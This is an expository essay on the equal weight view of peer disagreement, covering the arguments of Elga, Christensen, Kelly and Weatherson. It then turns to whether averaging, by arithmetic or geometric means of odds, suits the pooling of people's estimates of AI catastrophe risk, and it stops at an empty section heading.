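# The equal weight view of peer disagreement and its use in estimates of AI risk

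## What the equal weight view says and why Elga holds it

The equal weight view is a position in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. On this view, when someone whose judgement you rate as highly as your own considers the same question and reaches a different answer, you should give their opinion exactly as much weight as yours. Adam Elga named the view and gave its most exact statement in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), which the journal *Noûs* published in 2007. The view is a form of conciliationism, the family of views on which such a disagreement requires you to move at least some way towards the other person's opinion. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) is a recent defence of the family.

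People who estimate when advanced AI will arrive, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, disagree a great deal. The equal weight view seems to give a reason to average their estimates, but whether it does depends on what the view requires, which is less obvious than its name suggests.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard example. Five friends finish dinner and agree to tip 20% and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. A friend does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times before. You nearly always agree, and when you don't, your friend is right as often as you are. This time, neither of you is especially tired or has had much more wine than the other, and both of you felt as sure as usual.

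Christensen thinks that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until you have roughly equal credence in both. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The two credences can each be below 0.5, since you may both have made a mistake. Having equal credence in the two answers is no reason to conclude that the share is $44, because neither person's arithmetic supports that figure.

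The two diners are what philosophers call epistemic peers, a term with two different meanings. Thomas Kelly (2006) uses it for people who are equals in general intellectual virtues, such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and who have had equal exposure to the evidence and arguments on the question. For Elga, you count your friend as a peer about a claim if, before you both judge it, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

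A person can be your peer under one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose you think your friend matches you in intelligence, care and information, but would probably be the one in error if you disagreed about this particular claim. Kelly could still call her your peer, but Elga thinks that would be odd. Conversely, a friend who has read half as much as you but reasons much better could be a peer in Elga's sense but not in Kelly's. Elga's definition also makes peerhood a matter of your own opinion. If misleading evidence suggests that a wise advisor is a fool, you have to go by that assessment.

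Most importantly, Elga's definition of a peer is tied to the question at hand. If two people answer the same yes-or-no questions with equal accuracy overall, each must be right in half of their disagreements, because exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. But that holds only over the whole set of questions. Your friend might be right when you disagree about percentages, and you might be right when you disagree about long addition. Equally good track records therefore make her a peer about tonight's bill only if you have no reason to think the bill is unusual.

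### From full deference to partial deference

Elga comes to peers by way of a simpler case, in which you defer to someone completely. Your local weather forecaster has all the weather data that you have and more, and you trust what she does with it. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so do you. Elga calls such a person an expert for you. Write P for your own probabilities and P′ for a set of probabilities that the advisor might turn out to have. You treat the advisor as an expert if, for every claim H,

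P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H).

The vertical bar means "given that". So your probability for H, given that the advisor's probabilities are P′, is the number P′ assigns to H.

Now suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who has no idea, gives rain a 5% chance. Copying her number would throw away something important that you know. You still trust her judgement, though, so you should adopt the number she would give if someone told her about the seeding. An advisor whom you treat like this is a guru:

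P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is what you know and the advisor does not. If her probability for rain given cloud-seeding is, say, 70%, then yours should be 70%, however low her announced forecast. The "reflection" in Elga's title comes from applying the same idea to yourself. Someone who had sushi this morning, and who expects to have forgotten it in a year, should treat that future self as a guru and not as an expert.

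Nearly all real advice calls for only partial deference. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain of your ability to spot perfect advisors. Elga divides the problem into rating the advisor's judgement against your own and working out, given that rating, what to do with the advisor's opinion. He doesn't say how to rate people, because he considers the matter "huge, difficult, and domain-specific", so his rule takes the rating as an input.

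The rule is this. When you find out that an advisor disagrees with you, the probability you give to being right should equal your prior probability of being right, conditional on what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. In symbols:

new P(I am right) = prior P(I am right | circumstances of the disagreement).

Your "prior" opinion of the advisor, in Elga's sense, is your opinion of her with your reasoning about the disputed question, and what you know of hers, set aside. It need not be an opinion you held earlier, since you may have thought the question through years before you met her. Elga compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez, leaving out everything you read in the tabloids, when you have also met her in person. You can usually answer a question like that without remembering a time before you read the tabloids.

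The circumstances can include many details. For a dispute over a multiplication, Elga lists how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee each of you drank, how confident each of you was before comparing answers, and whether the sum involves carrying many 1s, which your friend may be bad at. The circumstances cannot include the detailed reasoning that led you to your answer. If they did, you would have to think through the disputed question to work out the "prior" probability, and the rule would amount only to the uncontroversial advice to update on everything you learn. Much of the later argument depends on this restriction. Christensen defends a version of it, under the name Independence, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*.

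With a peer, the prior probability that you would be right in a disagreement is 50%, so once you disagree, you should be 50% confident that you are right. The rule also covers people you don't regard as peers. Suppose your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in the heat, and you were 80% confident that she would be the one in error if you disagreed on a hot day. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong. Likewise, if you expect your doctor to be right in nine out of ten disagreements with you about rashes, then after such a disagreement your confidence in your own diagnosis should be 10%. The name "equal weight" is therefore slightly unfortunate, because the view gives the two opinions equal weight only when you expected each of you to be equally likely to be right.

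### The absurd answer

An obvious objection is that peers sometimes give absurd answers. Elga imagines a modest dinner at which you calculate a share of $28 and your friend calculates $280. In Christensen's published version, your answer is $43 and your friend's is $450, which is more than the whole bill. It seems you don't have to take $450 as seriously as $43, whatever your friend's record.

Elga agrees, and he thinks his rule gives that result. One circumstance of the disagreement is that your friend's answer strikes you as insane. Before doing the sum, you would have expected the two of you to be equally reliable in an ordinary dispute, but you would have thought yourself much more likely to be right in one where her answer struck you as insane. Under his rule, you should therefore be just as confident in your own answer now.

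This depends on your knowing how her answer looks to you but not how yours looks to her. Suppose she finds your $28 as crazy as you find her $280, and that in many such episodes between you, each of you has had to back down about half the time. Then Elga accepts that you should be 50-50 between the two answers.

Christensen explains the case differently. Besides doing the arithmetic, you have made a common-sense check by noticing that a share can't exceed the total. Such checks are much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and you have no reason to think your friend did the same check.

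Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts the view but rejects both of these explanations. Against Christensen, he objects that your evidence that you checked is your memory of the reasoning you were supposed to set aside. Against Elga, he objects that $450 is obviously wrong, and that no facts about how your friend feels or how past disputes went could make it reasonable to take that answer seriously.

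The objection to Elga seems weaker than it sounds. If answers that struck you as insane had turned out to be correct half the time, you would be a poor judge of what is insane, and it would be about right to split your confidence evenly between $28 and $280. The verdict is hard to accept for $450 because nobody can seriously imagine that track record. People who can read a bill do not find half the time that one person's share was more than the total.

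### Why the rule is not an average

Elga's rule does not mention averaging, and he writes that, despite its name, the equal weight view "does not in general call for simply averaging" your probabilities with your advisor's. This is because you may rate the same person differently on different subjects. You might consider an advisor your peer in arithmetic but less reliable than you on euthanasia, and no single way of averaging all your beliefs with all of hers could reflect both ratings.

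The remark leaves open how someone should respond to a single peer on a single question, and many philosophers assume that the two should average their credences in that case. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes the equal weight view to mean that an agnostic with credence 0.5 that God exists and an atheist with credence 0.1 should both move to 0.3. Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, also takes it to require a simple average. Christensen more cautiously recommends coming close to "splitting the difference".

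When peers are equally confident in opposite directions, for example at 0.8 and 0.2, Elga's rule and the average both give 0.5, but in other cases they can give different answers. In a footnote, Elga extends his rule from being right or wrong to credences. Your probability for the claim should equal your prior probability for it, conditional on what you and your advisor each concluded. This version also applies when you agree. Suppose that you and a peer each answer questions of some kind correctly 80% of the time, that your mistakes are independent, and that before thinking about the claim you would have given it a 50% chance. You both conclude, with 80% confidence, that it is true. The average is 80%, but Elga's rule gives the prior probability that the claim is true given that you both say so, which is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

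Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, tried to turn "equal weight" into a precise rule for changing credences and found that straight averaging also clashes with the standard Bayesian way of learning from evidence. In their example, one person has a credence of 0.3 in p and 0.1 in "p and q", so her credence in q given p is about 0.33. Her peer's credences are 0.8 and 0.55, so his credence in q given p is about 0.69. If they learn that p is true and then average, their credence in q is 0.51. If they average first and then learn that p is true, it is 0.59, even though they have learned the same things. Anyone who wants to get from Elga's view to averaging therefore needs a separate argument for it.

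### The bootstrapping argument

Elga's argument for the equal weight view starts with an example. You and a friend watch a long series of horse races, judge independently who won each one, and then compare verdicts. Nobody ever tells you who actually won.

1. At the start, you think that if the two of you disagree about a race, you are equally likely to be mistaken.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that whenever you do disagree you may be 70% confident that you are the one who is right.
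3. Then after 100 disagreements you should expect to have been right in about 70 of them. If you treat the races as independent, you should be all but certain that you were right in more than half.
4. A better record is evidence of better judgement, so you should conclude that you are the better judge.
5. But all you have done is compare your verdicts with your friend's. That can't be evidence that she made most of the mistakes.
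6. So you may not be 70% confident in step 2, nor may you have any other figure above 50%.

A parallel argument rules out figures below 50%, since they would let you "discover", in the same way, that your friend is the better judge. Elga then repeats the argument, replacing the races with claims that you and your friend assess using the same evidence, and finds the result just as absurd.

Philosophers call this fallacy bootstrapping. The usual example is someone who checks their colour vision by looking at many red walls. Each time, they note that the wall looks red and, relying on their own sight, that it is red. They then conclude that their colour vision must be excellent.

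The argument is against two other views. According to the extra weight view, you may favour your own assessment over a peer's because it is yours. According to the right-reasons view, whoever in fact judged the shared evidence correctly may keep their opinion. The equal weight view seems to forbid firm opinions on anything controversial, and accepting either alternative would ease that worry.

Kelly thinks the argument succeeds against the extra weight view. It would be bizarre if two people could each cite the same disagreements as proof of their own superiority, and more bizarre if the worse judge could do so when his own errors had caused the disagreements. But Kelly denies that the argument works against his total evidence view, on which what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. Step 2 describes a fixed policy of being 70% confident whenever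 you disagree, and Kelly rejects all such policies. He thinks your confidence should vary between disputes depending on what the evidence supports, and that in some disputes you should think you are probably the one who made the mistake.

Kelly does accept a more limited kind of bootstrapping. Suppose you begin by regarding a friend as a peer, and the two of you then disagree many times. In the great majority of cases your position really is better supported, and you hold it because you appreciate the evidence more accurately than your friend does. Kelly sees nothing absurd in your gradually concluding that you are the better judge. He also describes a seminar in which a classmate seems sensible at the first meeting but then, week after week, uses arguments you find flimsy to defend views you reject. By the end of the semester you no longer think of the classmate as a peer. Kelly argues that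 this can be reasonable, and that an argument that rules it out proves too much.

Kelly is right that Elga's argument, as worded, attacks a fixed policy. But Elga had noticed the gap. He grants in a footnote that believers in right reasons allow bootstrapping only to the person who really did judge better, and he calls it absurd even then. So he and Kelly disagree about whether that conclusion is absurd, and the choice of horse races as the example matters a great deal to that question. Kelly also thinks you should go to 50-50 when you and a friend disagree about a close finish, because how the race looked to each of you is evidence, and together the two pieces of evidence favour neither horse. Since you and your friend start with different evidence, Kelly can accept the verdict here and refuse to extend it to people who reason differently from the same evidence, which is the kind of disagreement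 at issue. Bogardus, who sides with Elga, concedes that the bootstrapping argument would lose much or all of its force without intuitions about particular cases.

Cohen offers a better reason for extending the verdict. For Kelly, the person who judged correctly is entitled to more confidence because she recognised what the evidence supported. But recognising something involves knowing it, and Cohen argues that once she meets a peer who disagrees, she no longer knows that her assessment was correct. It may still be correct, but she can't use that to favour herself, because she now has nothing that shows it is. This reply seems strong wherever her only ground is that the evidence looked clear to her, since it looked equally clear to the peer. Kelly allows that seeing through a bad argument and dogmatically missing a good one can feel the same from the inside.

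The seminar case is a weaker objection to Elga's rule than to his argument for it. Under the rule, you may consider how absurd you find someone's answers. If you would have said in advance that a person whose replies keep striking you as evasive is probably the one in error, you may judge your classmate less likely to be right for that reason. You may not do so if your own replies strike the classmate the same way and you have no independent reason to trust your reaction more.

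Kelly's remaining objection is that Elga's view makes your conclusions depend on the order in which you learn things. Elga allows you to deny that someone is your peer because you think they are wrong about many related questions. Suppose you first discover all the moral questions on which you and a friend disagree, and only later the many on which you agree. You never count the friend as a peer, so you keep your views. But if you discover the agreements first, you already count the friend as a peer when the disagreements emerge, and you have to suspend judgement on every disputed question. You end up with the same information in both cases. Elga can answer only part of this objection, by pointing out that his "prior" has nothing to do with time. Once you know all your friend's opinions, you can set aside your reasoning on one disputed question and rate the friend on everything else, in whatever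 order you learned it. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, argues that applying Elga's rule and then updating on other evidence can still lead to a different credence from updating first and then applying the rule.

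## Kelly's objections and Christensen's defence

Kelly defended the right-reasons view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006, though later writers date it to 2005). Elga and Christensen responded in 2007. By the time Kelly replied to them in 2010, he had given up part of his original position, which made his new objections stronger.

### The right-reasons view

In the first paper, Kelly argues that once you have studied the evidence on a question thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement alone gives you no good reason to change your mind. The obvious reply is that you and your peer are equally clever and have read the same things, so nothing seems to entitle you to prefer your own answer. Cohen argues that an opinion isn't more rational merely because it is yours, just as in ethics an action isn't permissible merely because you are the one doing it.

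Kelly answers that you and your peer are guaranteed to be equals only until you look at the evidence. One of you may then judge it well and the other badly, and that should affect whose conclusion you trust. You needn't think you are the better reasoner in general, since two equally skilled chess players don't draw every game. Kelly accepts that your peer can say the same about you, and thinks that which of you is reasonable typically depends on which of you judged the evidence well.

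Kelly supports this with Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the clear one behind. Suppose that philosophers who know the arguments are split about evenly. Now imagine another world with the same arguments and the same kind of brains, in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to favour taking one box. Kelly thinks it would be very odd for a student who had worked through all the arguments to reach one conclusion in our world and another in the unanimous one. Even in the unanimous world, he argues, she can see that equally able people might have found the case for two boxes convincing. He thinks her conclusion should depend on how good that case is, which she can judge for herself.

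Kelly also worries about double-counting. When your friend lists her reasons for believing something, she doesn't include the fact that she believes it. If you have already considered all her reasons, treating her belief as another one seems to count the same evidence twice. Similarly, an insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but an insurer who knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove would not need to consider the driver's age. Kelly did not think this argument was decisive, and he later abandoned the conclusion he had drawn from it.

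### Evidence that you have made a mistake

Christensen replies that this reasoning would also let you ignore many peers at once. Suppose you work out your share of a restaurant bill, and 17 other diners, all experts at mental arithmetic, agree on a different figure. On the right-reasons view, you can stay exactly as confident if your figure happens to be correct. Christensen argues persuasively that this would be grossly irrational even if your figure is correct.

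The point doesn't depend on other people's opinions. Suppose a doctor has just worked out a patient's dose when she learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that causes 99% of people who take it to make mistakes in tasks like this. She clearly ought to have someone check the dose before she hands over the prescription, even if she is among the unaffected 1%, because she can't rationally be confident in her calculation. Philosophers call information like this higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well someone has judged their other evidence.

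For the same reason, Christensen rejects Kelly's verdict on the two worlds. You already know that you are fallible and that someone as able as you could disagree with you, so you learn nothing new from the mere possibility of disagreement. A peer's actual disagreement makes it more likely that you have made a mistake on this particular question. You can't learn this by imagining what a reasonable peer would think, because if you have misjudged the arguments, you will probably misjudge a reasonable person's view of them too. A student who favours one box should therefore be less confident in the divided world than in the unanimous one.

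Kelly's example is persuasive partly because he stipulates that the consensus is an accident. A student who knew that would be right to discount the consensus. But a real student would know only that every able person who had studied the problem had reached the same answer, which is usually a sign that the arguments for that answer are better.

Christensen admits that his position has the odd consequence that a perfectly rational thinker who was certain of being so would have no reason to care what equally informed people thought. Someone who judges the evidence correctly and then moves towards a mistaken peer also ends up with a less accurate opinion. But any misleading evidence can do that, and nobody concludes that we should ignore evidence.

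### Independence

To say when a disagreement should change your belief, Christensen needs a rule for deciding who is more likely to have made the mistake. You have to use some of your own beliefs to decide this. But you can't conclude that a fellow forecaster made the mistake just because you think the data make rain 55% likely and she said 45%. The principle of Independence is meant to rule this out. Christensen's 2011 version requires that, when you decide whether to change your belief about P, you assess the credentials of another person's belief about P without relying on the reasoning behind your own initial belief.

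This leads almost directly to splitting the difference. Suppose two doctors agree that either theory A or theory B must explain a patient's symptoms. The first gives A 65% and B 35%, and the second gives the reverse. If the first doctor sets aside her reasoning about the case, she has no reason to think the second is more likely to be wrong than she is, so she should move toward the second doctor's view. To work out how far, Christensen asks what she should do if she knew from long experience that the second doctor was slightly more reliable. Surely she should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway. If so, she should move exactly halfway when the two are equally reliable.

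Like Elga, Christensen doesn't think peers should always average their credences. If you reach a credence of 0.92 after allowing for your own fallibility, and a peer reaches 0.91 in much the same way, her opinion should raise your credence above 0.92, whereas averaging would lower it.

Independence only restricts how you assess the other person, so you need a further principle to get from that assessment to a new credence. One candidate is that you should move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think that you are more reliable. Christensen rejects this because some people dispute nearly everything you believe. He imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded, and that Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight. Once you set aside everything the man disputes, you have almost nothing left to show that you are more reliable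 than he is. Christensen proposes instead that how far you should move depends on how strong your independent reasons are for thinking that the other person knows as much as you do and reasons as well. You have no such reasons for the man in the hat. On this principle, you don't have to treat someone as a peer if you know nothing about how reliable they are.

### Kelly's objections of 2010

In the earlier paper Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence about what the shared evidence supports, but doubted that it bears on the disputed question itself. By 2010 he had given up that doubt. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure that they don't influence each other, and they all declare it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically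 certain of the conjecture. And if the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should already have lowered it a little. Otherwise she could disregard each verdict in turn and never become less confident.

Kelly still thinks that the equal weight view goes wrong, because it gives all the weight to people's opinions and none to the evidence behind them. Suppose that you have a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis, your peer has a credence of 0.8, and your shared evidence supports 0.2. Kelly takes equal weight to require that you both move to 0.5, and it would require the same if the evidence supported 0.8 or any other figure. He can accept that you should move a little, but he finds it implausible that you should both move equally far when you had responded reasonably to the evidence and your peer had not. Splitting the difference would make sense for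 an outsider who knew only the two opinions, but you also have the evidence.

In his next case, which is worse for the view, the evidence supports 0.3, but you arrive at 0.7 and your peer at 0.9. After discussing the same weak evidence, you both settle on 0.8. Neither of you was reasonable before you met, but the equal weight view seems to imply that you both are now. Kelly adds that if the average opinion determines what is reasonable for four, three or two peers, it should also do so for one. A generally competent person who had not yet consulted anyone would then be reasonable in believing whatever they concluded.

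On Kelly's total evidence view, the reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. If the evidence supports 0.2 and two peers hold credences of 0.2 and 0.8, their opinions have equal weight and together support 0.5. The reasonable credence then lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Kelly gives no formula for the exact value, and he doesn't think there is a general answer to which kind of evidence matters more.

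As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence, which stays the same. If infinitely many peers split evenly, Kelly thinks that they should all suspend judgement, whatever the original evidence supports. He also accepts that if a large number of generally reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, it would typically be reasonable for them to believe its conclusion once they learned that they agreed. His view and the equal weight view therefore require nearly the same thing in large groups, provided that people formed their opinions independently, and differ most in pairs and small groups.

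### Whether Independence throws evidence away

Christensen agrees that the two people who settle on 0.8 are being unreasonable, but denies that his view implies otherwise. Conciliationism is a theory of how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees. You can respond correctly to that fact and still have an unreasonable credence because you misjudged the original evidence. The two peers have each taken proper account of the other's opinion, but they still ought to reassess that evidence.

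Kelly had anticipated a reply like this. In the 0.2 and 0.8 case, both people end up at 0.5 with the same evidence, which consists of the original material and the fact that one of them concluded 0.2 from it and the other 0.8. How can 0.5 then be reasonable for one of them and not for the other?

Christensen answers that the same fact can matter as evidence for one person and not for another. Suppose you are in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, and there is a 50% chance that you have taken it. You should become much less confident in your answer to an algebra problem, but whether you took the drug is irrelevant to anyone else working on the problem. In the same way, you can check your reasoning against a peer's opinion but not against your own. You don't become surer that a sum comes to 43 by noticing that you think it does. The person who correctly started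 at 0.2 has one new sign that she made a mistake, so she should move to 0.5. For the person who started at 0.8, the original evidence and the peer's opinion both support 0.2, so he is still too high if he stops at 0.5. An outsider who has the evidence and regards both people as peers should end up between 0.2 and 0.5, as Kelly says.

This also answers the one-person objection, since your own opinion can't serve as a check on itself. But the defence narrows what the equal weight view claims. Two forecasters who have both misread the evidence can respond correctly to their disagreement by splitting the difference and still end up with an estimate that neither is justified in holding.

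Kelly has since argued that Independence is unnecessary. He thinks an older principle, that you must go by your total evidence, explains why you can't just insist that you are right and dismiss an expert who contradicts you. Your total evidence now includes her opinion and no longer supports your belief. Christensen (2018) replies with two examples in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*.

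- In a multiple-choice test, the examiners have assigned the right answers at random to five letters. Before reading a question, you have a credence of 0.2 in option C, which is "15". Then you see that the problem is 2.5 × (9 − 3), do the sum, and become almost certain of C.
- In another test, you do the same sum and get 15. You then learn that you had taken a drug that makes people get such sums wrong four times out of five while they feel perfectly clear-headed. Your credence in 15 should fall to about 0.2.

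In both tests you have a statistic that suggests 0.2 and a calculation that proves the answer is 15. The calculation overrides the statistic in the first test but not in the second. The instruction to use your total evidence doesn't explain this difference. The difference makes sense if evidence about your own reliability requires you to set the calculation aside, at least partly, while you decide how far to trust it. This seems to be the best argument for some form of Independence.

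It is still unclear how much to set aside. Almost any of your beliefs might lend some support to the one in dispute, and if you set them all aside, you couldn't assess anybody. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the steps the other person disputes, but you often don't know which steps those are. He also has no general formula for how much to change your confidence. He fairly points out that his opponents have none either, and that anyone who thinks the drugged doctor should lose confidence faces the same difficulties.

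### Whether there must be a single rational credence

Kelly thinks the equal weight view also depends on a very strong assumption, the uniqueness thesis, which says that any body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a given claim rational. Suppose the thesis is false, and you have a credence of 0.7 while a peer with the same evidence is slightly less confident. Both credences are perfectly reasonable, and you both knew this before you met. Kelly sees no reason for either of you to move, so he concludes that a defender of equal weight has to say that such a case is impossible. For Bayesians, who start from prior probabilities and update them as evidence comes in, the uniqueness thesis would mean that there is only one rational set of priors. Even Bayesians who place strict limits on priors mostly reject that.

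Christensen finds the thesis attractive but denies that he needs it. The two doctors might disagree because one gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and the other to its fit with the data. Both weightings may be reasonable, but a large enough disagreement is still evidence that at least one doctor has strayed outside the reasonable range. He also considers a case in which the treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor would be wrong to admit that her colleague's 35% is as well supported as her own 65%, and then order the treatment because 65% happens to be the figure she reached. If her colleague's way of weighing evidence leads to accurate beliefs as often as hers does, she has no reason to think that hers has done better this time.

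Christensen seems to have the stronger argument. Kelly's argument would work if a peer's opinion mattered only as a sign that you had been irrational. But Elga defines peers by how likely they are to be right, and two people who disagree about whether the patient has A or B can't both be right, even if both are reasonable. Kelly's example is also convincing partly because the two credences are so close that splitting the difference with a peer at 0.69 changes your credence by only half a percentage point.

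### Whether the view defeats itself

Many philosophers reject the equal weight view, including some whom its defenders would regard as peers. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, reprints an argument from 2007 that this defeats the equal weight view. Apollo, who believes in equal weight, has a credence of 0.7 that an injured baseball star will play. His friend Telemachus, a peer about baseball, has a credence of 0.3, so Apollo moves to 0.5. Then Telemachus and another friend, Tom, tell him that they reject equal weight in favour of the right-reasons view. Apollo regards them as the peers of himself and Adam, who had persuaded him of equal weight, so by his own principle his credence in equal weight should fall to 0.5. He is then only half confident in the view but still follows it completely on baseball. On the right-reasons view, his credence that the star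 will play should be 0.7, since that is what the evidence supports. Weatherson argues that keeping this credence at 0.5 makes sense only if Apollo is certain of equal weight, which the view itself rules out.

Apollo might compromise at 0.6, halfway between what the two theories require. Weatherson replies that this compromise isn't stable. Telemachus and Tom have no confidence in equal weight, and they also deny that Apollo should have lowered his confidence in it only to 0.5. If Apollo splits that difference too, his confidence falls to 0.25, then lower with each round, and he can stop only at zero. This part of the argument is less convincing, because each round counts Telemachus and Tom's one objection to equal weight again as if it were a new disagreement.

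In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga agreed that a view that requires people to conciliate about everything, including the view itself, gives inconsistent advice. He compared it to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster and also recommends following a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster, so that nobody could take all of its advice. He therefore exempted disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. He argued that this isn't special pleading, because any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. Weatherson had already asked why, if defenders of equal weight can refuse to conciliate about their view, other people can't do the same about whatever they believe. Elga's argument provides an answer, since it covers only fundamental rules, and a belief about baseball isn't one.

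Christensen's reply in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) seems better, because it needs no exemption. He considers a much weaker principle. If you have thought casually about a question for ten minutes, and then learn that many smarter and better-informed people have thought hard about it and independently agree that you are wrong, you shouldn't go on believing your answer. Almost everyone accepts this. Yet it could undermine itself in the same way, if you had thought about the principle for ten minutes and then learned that many such people rejected it. The principle could still be true, even though it would require you to doubt it in that situation.

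Weatherson now thinks his argument counts against one possible motivation for the equal weight view, not against the view itself. If he is right, Apollo's compromise looks sensible. Someone who is unsure whether to split the difference with a peer can still move part of the way toward the peer's view.

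## From equal weight to an average of AI estimates

Elga's rule does not in general amount to averaging, so someone who fully accepts the equal weight view still needs a reason to average people's estimates. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) is the fullest attempt to give one within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Lewis argues that your own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's, and so on nearly every question your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and the people who know more than you.

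### Lewis's argument

Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other all their reasons, and Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice has 0.4. Oliver knows their credences and that they are peers, but he knows nothing about the tree. Lewis thinks Oliver should settle on 0.6. Oliver has no reason to favour either person, and over thousands of such trees he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any better reason than Oliver to think the other is the one missing something.

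The obvious objection, which Kelly also makes, is that Adam has evidence about the tree and Oliver doesn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his assessment of that evidence. If Adam moved to 0.6 and then went back up a little because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice. This reverses Kelly's early double-counting argument, since Lewis worries about counting your own reasons on top of your belief.

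The reply is fairly convincing when two people have already shared all their evidence. But Lewis also applies it to people who exchange only their numbers, which can leave out something important. He himself gives an example from Hal Finney in a footnote. Someone flips two coins out of sight. You learn that the first landed heads, and another person learns that the second did. Asked for the probability that both are heads, you each say 1/2. Either of you would have said 0 after learning of a tail, so once you hear each other's answers, you should both be certain of two heads, but the average is still 1/2. No formula that uses only the two numbers can be right both here and when two people say 1/2 about a single unseen coin, because in that case they should stay at 1/2.

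Lewis also assumes that people's estimates scatter independently around the truth. He compares credences to guesses about the number of sweets in a jar. If the guesses scatter this way, the average of ten will typically be about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of a hundred about ten times as accurate. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, and people who discuss AI risk with each other don't make their errors independently.

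Even when people form their opinions independently, the numbers they publish may not be independent. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's 0.8 and moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Charlie, who also reached 0.4 on his own, averages his number with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's new 0.6, and gets 0.6. He should have got about 0.53, the average of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, but he counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two credences. They should publish the one they reach on their own and act on the one that takes everyone else's opinions into account. This also answers the worry that modest people would stop thinking for themselves and never discover anything. But it only works if people say which credence they are reporting, and a survey that just asks for "your probability" won't show which one they gave.

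Other critics point to mavericks who were right when the experts were wrong. Lewis answers that modesty only has to do better overall, and that more mavericks turn out to be wrong than right. That seems true, and it supports giving other people's views a lot of weight, but it doesn't support any particular way of combining their estimates. Lewis admits that straight averaging "doesn't quite work" as a rule for peers, and expects a more precise rule to give nearly the same results. But different rules give very different results for small probabilities, which matter most in debates about AI risk.

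### Which average?

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, take equal weight to require only that you would get the same result if the two people swapped credences. Many pooling rules (formulas for combining several people's credences into one) meet that condition. Philosophers may have overlooked this because they like examples in which two peers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2. Any rule that treats the two people alike, and treats a claim and its negation alike, gives 0.5 in those cases.

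Suppose you put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a peer puts it at 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the odds here are 1/99 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives about 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 9.1%.

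The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the higher estimate. If the other person's estimate is 50% and you lower yours from 1% to one in a million, the mean only falls from 25.5% to 25%, even though you now think a catastrophe is ten thousand times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 9.1% to 0.1%. With the geometric mean, the person closest to certainty has the most influence, and a single estimate of exactly zero can make a large group's result zero.

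The best argument for the arithmetic mean is that it follows from the laws of probability if you think one of you has the right probability and you have no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 50%, so the overall risk is 25.5%. This is a natural way to think about a dispute over whether some argument for AI risk is sound. The assumption that one of you is right resembles Elga's definition of a peer, except that Elga's peers can both be wrong, as the two diners can.

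The case for the geometric mean instead assumes that you and your peer have both slightly misjudged the same evidence, one of you too high and the other too low. Lewis describes peers this way, as people who each fall short of an ideal observer. Errors near zero can't be symmetric in percentage points, because someone who says 1% might be 20 points too low but can't be 20 points too high. More plausibly, they are as likely to overestimate the odds by a given factor as to underestimate them by that factor, and the midpoint is then the geometric mean of the odds. So Lewis's description of peers seems to fit the geometric mean, 9.1%, better than the arithmetic mean, 25.5%.

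Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, connects the two rules to two ways of measuring how far apart people's credences are. The arithmetic mean minimises the average squared distance from the credences in the group. Geometric pooling, which for a single yes-or-no claim is the same as the geometric mean of odds, minimises a distance measure used in information theory. Pettigrew doesn't think this settles which rule to use, because choosing between the measures would need a separate argument.

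### Estimates with more than one step

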